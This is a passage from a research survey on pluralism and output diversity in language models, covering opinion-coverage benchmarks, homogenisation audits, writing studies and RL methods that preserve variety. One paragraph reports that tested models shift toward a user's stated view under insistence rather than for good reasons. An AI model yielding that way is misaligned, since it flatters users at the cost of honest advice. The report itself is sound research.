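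Zhang and colleagues look for variety across answers, while Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, test whether a single answer represents many people at once. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 on average.

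The votes on a gun control question produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, stricter laws (favoured by 61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the number of people who held it, the answer would score 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight answers represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. When groups were weighted by size, the average was 0.48, while an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52. So the models' answers often failed to satisfy the largest group as well as smaller ones.

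The cut-off makes coverage look a little worse than it is, because a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as missing even though the answer may have described its view fairly well. All eight models had already been post-trained, so the scores can't be used to tell whether post-training raised or lowered coverage. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) says that post-training tends to increase Overton pluralism because people rarely set out several views when they write online.

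Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute. Its ranking of the models correlated well with the human ranking, at 0.88. But its typical error on a single rating was 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 points from simply predicting the average of the same person's ratings of the other seven answers. It also predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score highest on the political questions, but people had ranked it seventh.

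*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with automatic judges. It tested whether models could count, match and classify the viewpoints in 3,810 short arguments, built from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics. The models often counted too many viewpoints and misread sentences that concede a point before rejecting it. A judge with these faults could overstate how many views an answer contains. PERSPECTRA tests how well models understand opinions, so it doesn't identify any group whose views the models leave out.

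### Portraits of groups

If a model's default answers don't reflect a group's opinions, a user can ask it to answer as a member of that group. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were asked to portray, but by similar amounts for each group, so the groups they had matched poorly at the start were still matched poorly afterwards.

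A model asked to answer as someone from a particular country can also exaggerate that country's views. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose this option 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked how a Russian would answer. With that prompt, it chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent of the time, although 42.1 per cent of Russians do. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Asking questions in Russian instead of naming the country still produced answers closer to another country's opinions than to Russia's.

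Hu and colleagues found that models were worst at simulating religious and ideological groups. The country models in PLURAL differed from one another much less than the countries did. A model's simulation of a group can therefore exaggerate what sets the group apart on one question and understate it on others, and in both cases it hides disagreement within the group.

Some tests of steerability reward a model for giving only a group's most common answer. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, put examples of a group's answers into the prompt and checked whether the model then predicted the group's most common answer to new questions. Accuracy improved on average, but not significantly for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it fell for Brazil. Suppose 45 per cent of Brazilians choose one option, 35 per cent another and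 20 per cent a third. A model that always gives the first option would be scored as correct, although it never gives the answers chosen by the other 55 per cent.

### What the answers should match

Researchers disagree about whether a model's answers should match a population's. For social scientists who want to simulate a survey, matching is the goal. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate many artificial respondents and weight them so that their combined answers reproduce known poll results, then test the weights on other questions from the same poll. The combined answers have to match the poll, but no single artificial respondent has to resemble a real group.

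The case for matching survey answers is weaker for an assistant that gives advice. Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a way to probe models and warn developers against maximising them, because a model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce its prejudices. Matching can also be useless to the person asking. If 41 per cent of Americans put the economy first, an assistant that argues for the economy 41 per cent of the time does little to help a user think about the question.

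Meta's stated aim for Llama 4 is closer to Overton pluralism. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote the company as wanting the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Anthropic's principles for the model in the 2023 study encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Neither developer names a population whose opinions the model should reproduce, so a poor match with a poll doesn't show that these models fall short of their developers' aims.

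An answer that presents "both sides" of gun control leaves out four of the six viewpoints. Llama 4 Maverick also covered fewer viewpoints than the older Llama 3.3, although Meta reports that Maverick shows a strong political lean half as often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a possible trade-off between neutrality and coverage, because the models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, which could easily be chance. But neutrality and coverage can differ, since a bland answer may avoid offending people without representing anyone's view.

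Coverage requires someone to decide which views count. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a set of viewpoints depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible, and suggests letting the set differ between groups. The six viewpoints on gun control came from Americans recruited online, and a panel in another country might have produced different ones.

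Mahbub and colleagues aim for steerability, which lets users choose the perspective. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that users may then hear only their own views, and want disagreement to remain visible in the conversation. They propose scoring whether a model changes its position for a reason or just because the user insists. In the job example, an assistant that has argued for staying might fairly change its advice on learning that a sister lives next door to the parents, but it should not do so because the user repeats, more crossly, that staying is out of the question.

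Vishwarupe and colleagues tried the score on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 198 test cases, and GPT-4o, with 100. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view, and both scored low on changing position for good reasons. The test is small, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide which reasons are good.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found a similar effect with a different method. It breaks real people's replies to a question into separate claims and measures how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Opinion surveys and most coverage tests don't tell the model what the user believes, so they may overestimate the range of views that users receive when they reveal their opinions.

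## Audits of open-ended output and studies of people who write with models

An audit of open-ended output collects many answers from a model to requests such as "Tell me a riddle" and measures how much they repeat one another, whereas survey questions give the model a fixed list of options. Researchers have also run experiments with writers, because people's own work could become more alike if many of them write with the same repetitive model.

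### Repeated answers to everyday requests

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 post-trained models on 1,100 requests, most from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers to each request and counted how many differed in substance. Two answers counted as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so changing only the names in a story didn't make it a different answer. A classifier applied this rule and agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of test pairs.

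Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 different answers in ten, GPT-4o 2.9 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.2. Smaller models usually varied more. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.7, and the 27-billion-parameter version 3.0. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count, 6.7, but scored lower than the small Gemma model on a measure that also rates quality, so part of its variety was of little use.

GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to get in 2023. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car. One person would probably name the same car every time, so the model is repetitive only compared with a group, but that is the right comparison if many people consult the same model. Three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human answers when the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation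 and asked for a different one.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared models with one another. They took 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They measured the similarity of two answers by comparing their embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When describing a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

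Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Of all Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61 per cent scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same request.

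The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the image in each of 2,150 answers from the original study. A river appeared in 90 per cent of them and weaving in 3 per cent, and the rest used many other images. They are right that the answers don't form two clusters, but one image appearing in 90 per cent of answers is still strong evidence of concentration. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

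Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying crowd workers for answers, but dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

### The range of arguments in a debate

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times* with answers to the same questions from models by five developers. Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments.

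One debate topic was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position. Others wrote about religious purification or about how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

The real difference is probably smaller than the gap between 65.3 and 3.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times but kept only one representative argument per model, which excluded the model's rarer arguments from the comparison. The newspaper had also invited its contributors, and editors tend to look for people who disagree with one another.

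Their other tests avoid some of these problems. They asked each model for a deliberately varied set of essays, and each set covered between 50 and 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 74 per cent, including 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but only 68 per cent of those that one person had made. The models were therefore most likely to miss the least common views, even when asked for variety.

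Kim and colleagues also tested steerability by giving each model a contributor's main argument, background and tone, and asking it to write from that person's perspective. This did not fully restore the range of reasons that different people give. When a model wrote for several contributors who shared a main argument, an average of 18 per cent of its supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41 per cent in the human essays.

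### A comparison with base models

These audits show that answers are alike but not why, because they don't compare models before and after post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with versions from successive stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe, using tasks in which being predictable is a disadvantage.

In their version of hide and seek, the model picks a hiding place and an opponent who knows the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, the opponent plays whatever beats the model's most likely move. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

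| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base model | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| After SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| After SFT and DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |

SFT and DPO account for most of the loss, and RLVR adds little or nothing. This agrees with the comparisons of Olmo checkpoints, although in both cases RLVR came last, when there was less variety left to remove.

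West and Potts also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, which was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin. Post-training therefore seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

In a small poetry contest, human raters compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but for overall preference on only one and for pleasantness on none. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If this holds more widely, a reward model fitted to such preferences would do little to reward originality. But the contest included only five poems per model on each topic, and picking the best poem favours a model whose output is uneven.

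### Why models from different developers agree

Models from separate companies could resemble one another because they learned from similar web text, because they trained on text written by other models, or because their reward models give high scores to similar responses. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but do not settle the question.

Models from different developers could come to give the same answers if they start out similar and each developer then narrows its own model. Suppose two developers' base models both split 40-30-20-10 on the job question. If each model answers once, the two give the same advice 30 per cent of the time. If post-training moves both models to 90-6-3-1, they agree 81 per cent of the time, although neither developer has used the other's data. This requires both to strengthen the same answer, which will happen if training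 favours whatever was already common.

The base models' slight preference for 7 fits this account, and the river metaphor may too. In ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that frontier models settled on different answers from one another, which also fits. Web text probably doesn't contain one especially common way to colour a particular map, so the models would have no common preference to exaggerate. But raters would have no favourite colouring either, so this result fits equally well with shared preferences in reward models.

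Some developers train on other models' text, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. Such training would explain the identical phrases about phone cases, but both models could also have learned them from ordinary advertising.

The best evidence of shared tastes comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. For each debate, the study compared essays that made a common argument with essays that made a unique one. When people had written all the essays, the evaluators favoured the common argument in 59 to 75 per cent of debates, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant. Because no model wrote these essays, a preference for the style of language models can't explain the result. A developer who used such an evaluator would therefore reward common arguments, but the study doesn't show that the five developers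 did so.

Comparing different developers' base models would show how much of the agreement exists before post-training. To separate the other two causes, a researcher could start from one base model and change only the source of the SFT answers or only the reward model.

### Essays written with a model's help

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) link what people write to the type of model that assists them. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. When writing with a model, participants could press a key to see five suggested continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

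A language model then summarised each essay as a list of key points, and Padmakumar and He measured how much the lists overlapped between essays on the same topic.

| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 79% | 78% | 74% |

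Only text-davinci-003 made the essays significantly more alike. Writers accepted a suggestion in about 70 per cent of requests with either model, so the difference wasn't due to heavier use of one model. The five continuations that text-davinci-003 offered at a time were also more similar to one another (0.20, compared with 0.11 for davinci). The points that writers contributed themselves were equally varied with both models, so the extra similarity came from the text the model supplied.

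This is the most direct evidence that a model's training can affect the variety of what people write. However, as in the early opinion studies, davinci was not the base model of text-davinci-003. The experiment also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. The effect was small, since similarity was only about 8 per cent higher than for essays written alone, and each writer used each model only briefly.

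Two studies from 2024 found a pattern that later work often repeats. Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Anderson and colleagues compared tools for generating ideas and found that people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but that the group's ideas were more alike, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026).

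*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) separated help with ideas from help with wording by comparing collections of metaphors that people had written with AI help at different stages. Most of the loss of variety occurred when the model helped generate ideas. Groups with more varied language backgrounds wrote more varied metaphors, but when they used AI, they kept this advantage only if people still supplied the ideas. The study suggests letting second-language writers work with the AI in their native language.

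Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that language models change the style of writing more than its ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. Such large collections cover far more writing than an experiment can, but make it harder to establish what caused a change.

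*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most experiments the person remains in charge and the model assists. The results may not apply when a model does most of the writing and a person contributes at only one stage.

### Better stories in a narrower collection

When writers take suggestions from a model, each story can improve while the collection becomes less varied, because each writer benefits from a good suggestion and does not see how many others received it. Suppose 100 writers have plots spread evenly over 20 kinds, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. A model then suggests the same new plot to everyone. Half the writers adopt it, and their stories average 7. The overall average rises from 5 to 6, but the probability that two random stories have different kinds of plot falls from 95 to 74 per cent.

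Every writer who switched made a sensible choice, so asking writers whether the tool helped them would not reveal the loss of variety. If the model had suggested a different plot of equal quality to each writer, the ratings would have risen just as much and the collection would not have narrowed. Padmakumar and He's results support this explanation, since writers used davinci's more varied suggestions just as often without a significant loss of variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might also expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though they could be more distracting than one.

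### Counting only usable answers

Most of these measures score a model higher for varied answers even when the answers are poor. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only usable answers should count. When they counted only those, the usual ranking of base and post-trained models was reversed.

One study used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify what a program receives as input but not what it should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched. Post-trained models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families scored higher than their base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than those trained with supervised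 fine-tuning alone.

When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, however, the models trained with reinforcement learning produced more repetition than the SFT models. An example shows how both results can hold. If 20 per cent of one model's programs work and no two working ones are the same, two programs drawn at random will both work and differ 4 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of another model's programs work but half of all working pairs are the same, this will happen 32 per cent of the time. The second model is more useful to someone who wants several working programs, although its working programs are less varied. ModeBench and the Olmo 3 comparison of correct answers measured variety among successes, so their findings don't conflict with those of Shypula and colleagues.

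The scoring rule for programs is also flawed because it counts a valid program and a failed one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5.

Shypula and colleagues found the same reversal on 100 creative writing prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to rate the stories' quality and similarity. Post-trained models wrote stories that were much more alike, but these models scored higher on a measure that multiplied difference by quality. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight quality gets and on how one model rates it.

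This matters more for contested questions. If the judge of quality prefers common arguments, a quality-adjusted measure will score rare views as poor answers and fall little when those views disappear. *NoveltyBench* takes its quality ratings from a reward model in the Skywork series. In Kim and colleagues' test, a later Skywork model favoured the common argument over the unique one in about three quarters of the debates.

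## Trials of changed rewards and training objectives

Developers who want to keep a model's range of answers can change what training rewards. Some methods are meant to stop entropy from falling or to limit how far the model moves. Others reward answers that differ from the rest, or train the model toward a different distribution. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on problems with checkable answers, so the evidence is mostly about solution strategies and little of it concerns values.

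### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus changes the objective to

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[H]$$

where H is the average entropy of the next-token distribution and η is the weight of the bonus. A model can earn this bonus by making varied mistakes. Huang and colleagues, who describe training as distribution matching, split the entropy of whole answers to a checkable problem into

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-\rho)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

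where ρ is the share of correct answers and h(ρ), at most one bit, is the entropy of the split between right and wrong. In their runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the figures are 40 bits and 10 bits. If accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent, total entropy falls from 34.7 to 23.0 bits, although the correct answers are as varied as before. A bonus on total entropy would work against this improvement.

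Gai and colleagues found that the bonus helped on tasks with many solutions and did harm on tasks with few.

| Task | Average correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 from an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), too large an entropy bonus raised entropy at nearly every position, and the outputs became largely meaningless tokens. Before training, only a few tokens had high entropy, such as "Once" or "Then" at the start of a reasoning step. The paper therefore suggests applying the bonus only at such tokens.

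### Limits on individual updates

GRPO often takes several update steps from one batch of samples. To keep the model from changing too much based on old samples, it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20 per cent. A token at 1 per cent can therefore reach only about 1.2 per cent before the next batch, while one at 50 per cent can reach 60 per cent. Clip-Higher, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO, raises this limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster.

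Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that a higher limit also lets common tokens keep growing. They loosened the limit for rare tokens and tightened it for common ones, which made entropy rise steadily during training. Wang and colleagues instead calculate p(H + log p) for each sampled token and ignore the tokens whose values are furthest from the batch average. Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the few tokens whose updates lower entropy most. Clip-Cov drops some of those updates, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them.

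Higher entropy doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its strategies. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by training two Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 problems with six algorithms. They grouped the valid correct solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the base model's. Accuracy in the table is for one try on MATH-500.

| Training | 3B: accuracy | 3B: strategies kept | 7B: accuracy | 7B: strategies kept |
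|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 96.0% | 72.8% | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 85.9% |

DAPO, which has looser clipping, kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO in both models, while the covariance methods kept slightly more. EP-GRPO, which scales updates by entropy and adds a signal for intermediate steps, kept the most. GTPO kept more than 80 per cent of the strategies even though its token entropy fell almost to zero early in training.

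That last result offers limited reassurance, because a base model with only 1.2 effective strategies per problem would keep 83 per cent of that number even if it lost all but one. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points may be chance. The 7B run with Clip-Cov later broke down, and the table gives its last checkpoint before that. Within 400 steps its accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent, as answers reached the length limit without giving a result.

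### Changing the KL penalty

D'Aliberti and colleagues tried a range of KL penalty coefficients on ModeBench with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Larger coefficients gave more diverse correct answers but a lower pass@8.

Another option is to reverse the penalty, charging β KL(π_ref‖π) instead of β KL(π‖π_ref). The reversed form is called forward KL, and it penalises a model heavily for nearly abandoning an answer that the reference model gives. Huang and colleagues derive the optimum for a step away from the current model, and the same algebra applies to a fixed reference:

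$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With raters split 55–45, a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, and a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal model under the reversed penalty outputs "stay" 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under the usual penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.01, the probability ratio between two otherwise equal answers is 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. At the same coefficient, the reversed penalty leaves minority answers with much more probability, but it still turns a small preference into a large majority.

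Huang and colleagues also tested a penalty that applies only to the mix of correct answers. In the earlier example, two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.4. If the model drops the wrong answer and gives the correct ones 67% and 33%, the usual penalty with a coefficient of 1 is 0.51, which is more than the 0.4 gained in accuracy. The conditional penalty is zero, because the correct answers are still at 2:1. To estimate the conditional penalty, the method takes log(π/π_ref) for each correct sample and subtracts the average over the correct samples. A correct solution then loses reward only if its probability has grown more than average for the correct samples.

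The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, using the conditional penalty in some runs and the usual one in others. The conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as the usual penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy. A model trained without a penalty did better on problems like those in training, but its performance collapsed on a much harder set. The researchers measured entropy over whole texts, so the trial doesn't show how many strategies the models retained.

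### Dividing a reward among copies

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, gives each sample the reward

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\,\epsilon)}$$

where p̂(o) is the share of the group's samples with outcome o, and ε limits how much a rare outcome can gain. If 15 of 16 samples give one correct answer and one gives another, the single sample gets 16 times its reward and the others get 16/15 times theirs. The two answers therefore earn the same total.

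This is the fitness-sharing formula if two samples count as fully similar when they have the same outcome and as completely different otherwise. In a group of G samples, the sharing sum for an outcome is its number of copies, Gp̂(o), so each copy receives r(o)/(Gp̂(o)). Apart from the limit ε, the only difference is the constant G, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

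The equilibrium is the same too. With a separate logit zᵢ for each outcome, Sinha and colleagues show that

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

Training stops changing the model when each answer's probability pᵢ equals its share of the total reward, rᵢ/Σrₖ. Rewards of 100, 60 and 40 therefore lead to probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the same proportions in which fitness sharing divides a population among peaks of those heights. Two equally correct answers end at 50 per cent each, whatever their starting probabilities, as long as the model still produces both.

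Like fitness sharing, the method also depends on the scoring scale. If a problem has two correct answers worth 1 each and a hundred wrong answers that each earn 0.1 for correct formatting, the wrong answers receive 83 per cent of the probability at equilibrium. Partial credit that does little harm in ordinary training could therefore severely reduce accuracy under this method.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model produced. FlowRL is another method designed to preserve variety.

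| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16 | 13 | 44 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32 | 27 | 90 |
| Boolean programs that fit observations | 10 | 11 | 61 |

These are large gains, but they don't show how often a single answer is correct. On the causal task, the result ranged from 18 per cent with groups of four to 44 per cent with the best combination of group size and ε.

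On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the method reduced the distance from the reward-proportional distribution by 89 per cent, from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, the distance fell by only 29 per cent, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. A group of samples gives a poorer estimate of how common each outcome is when there are more outcomes.

In a drug-design test, the method found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, while a standard algorithm found 5,695. On a harder version with a smaller budget, the method found 1,478 and the standard algorithm found one.

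All these tasks have outcomes that a program can match exactly. If every sampled text counted as its own outcome, each would have a share of 1/G and the scaling would have no effect.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

Gai and colleagues avoid counting outcomes by using the model's own probability for each answer y. Their method, differential smoothing, changes GRPO's advantage A to

$$A'=\begin{cases}A-\gamma_p\log\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ A+\gamma_n\log\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

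Because log π(y) is negative, an unlikely correct answer gains the most, and an unlikely wrong answer loses the most. In their theoretical version, the bonus for correct answers uses the base model's probability. With a bonus weight γ and a KL coefficient β, the optimal probability of a correct answer is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

If two correct answers start at 2:1, the optimum is 59–41 when γ is half of β, and 50–50 when the two are equal.

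On mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64. At 8,192 samples, GRPO scored 3.8 points below the base model, while differential smoothing scored 1.6 points above it. A method that directly rewarded pass@k slightly improved pass@64 but lowered pass@1, and its training collapsed on Countdown. Gai and colleagues measured pass@k, which can rise without the model using more strategies.

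### Majority voting with a reward for novelty

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model without an answer key. It samples a group of answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. This makes the majority answer more common, and if that answer is wrong, the model may stop producing the correct one.

EVOL-RL, from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, adds a novelty reward, borrowing the idea of balancing selection and variation from evolutionary computation. It compares the embeddings of the written-out reasoning and defines the novelty of response i as

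$$u_i=1-\tfrac12\left(\bar s_i+m_i\right)$$

where s̄ᵢ is its average similarity to responses on the same side of the vote and mᵢ is its similarity to the closest response in the whole group. Majority responses earn between 0.5 and 1 and minority ones between −1 and −0.5, depending on their novelty. No amount of novelty can therefore lift a minority response above a majority one.

Across two Qwen3 models, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL scored 5.3 points higher than TTRL on pass@1 and 11.8 points higher on pass@16. EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and looser clipping, so Zhou and colleagues removed its components one at a time. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME25, which none of these models saw in training.

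| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| Full EVOL-RL | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| Without the novelty reward | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7% / 34.3% | 6.6% / 27.8% |
| Without looser clipping | 11.4% / 31.3% | 8.1% / 31.1% |

The novelty reward helped in both settings, but on the small AIME24 set the entropy bonus and looser clipping mattered much more. EVOL-RL's success is therefore only partly evidence for rewarding novelty.

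Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large a bonus for rare answers has to be under TTRL. If 15 of 16 samples give the same answer, the majority reward gives each of them 1 more than the remaining sample. A bonus of −c log(p), where p is an answer's share of the samples, gives the rare answer c log 15 more than the common one. The rare answer therefore earns more overall only if c is above 1/log 15, or 0.37. With G samples and one differing answer, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1) if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added after that division must be two to three times as large. In their trial on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

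They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike doesn't change how the answers rank by probability. It can therefore keep a correct minority answer available, but it can't make that answer the majority.

### Rewards for differences in meaning

Some methods try to measure differences in meaning directly. DARLING uses a trained classifier to judge whether two answers are the same in substance, then multiplies an answer's quality reward by a score for how much it differs from the others. An unusual but poor answer therefore gets a low reward. SetPO scores the variety of a group of samples and rewards each sample for how much it adds to that variety.

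Diverse preference optimisation changes the pairs that DPO learns from. For each prompt, it takes a pool of answers and picks a rare answer from the good ones as the preferred answer and a common answer from the poor ones as the rejected answer. In the job example, a good reply that advises a fixed term abroad might be preferred to a poor reply that advises staying. Ordinary DPO might instead prefer a good reply that advises staying to a poor reply that advises going, which would push the model further toward its usual advice.

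### Changing the target

Other methods specify how probability should be divided among good answers. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, treat probability as a flow through the steps of building an answer, and train the model to produce each finished answer with probability proportional to its reward. FlowRL applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It did no better than GRPO on Sinha and colleagues' grids, even though the grids reward the spread that FlowRL aims for. The developers of a competing method ran that test, so FlowRL may have been poorly tuned.

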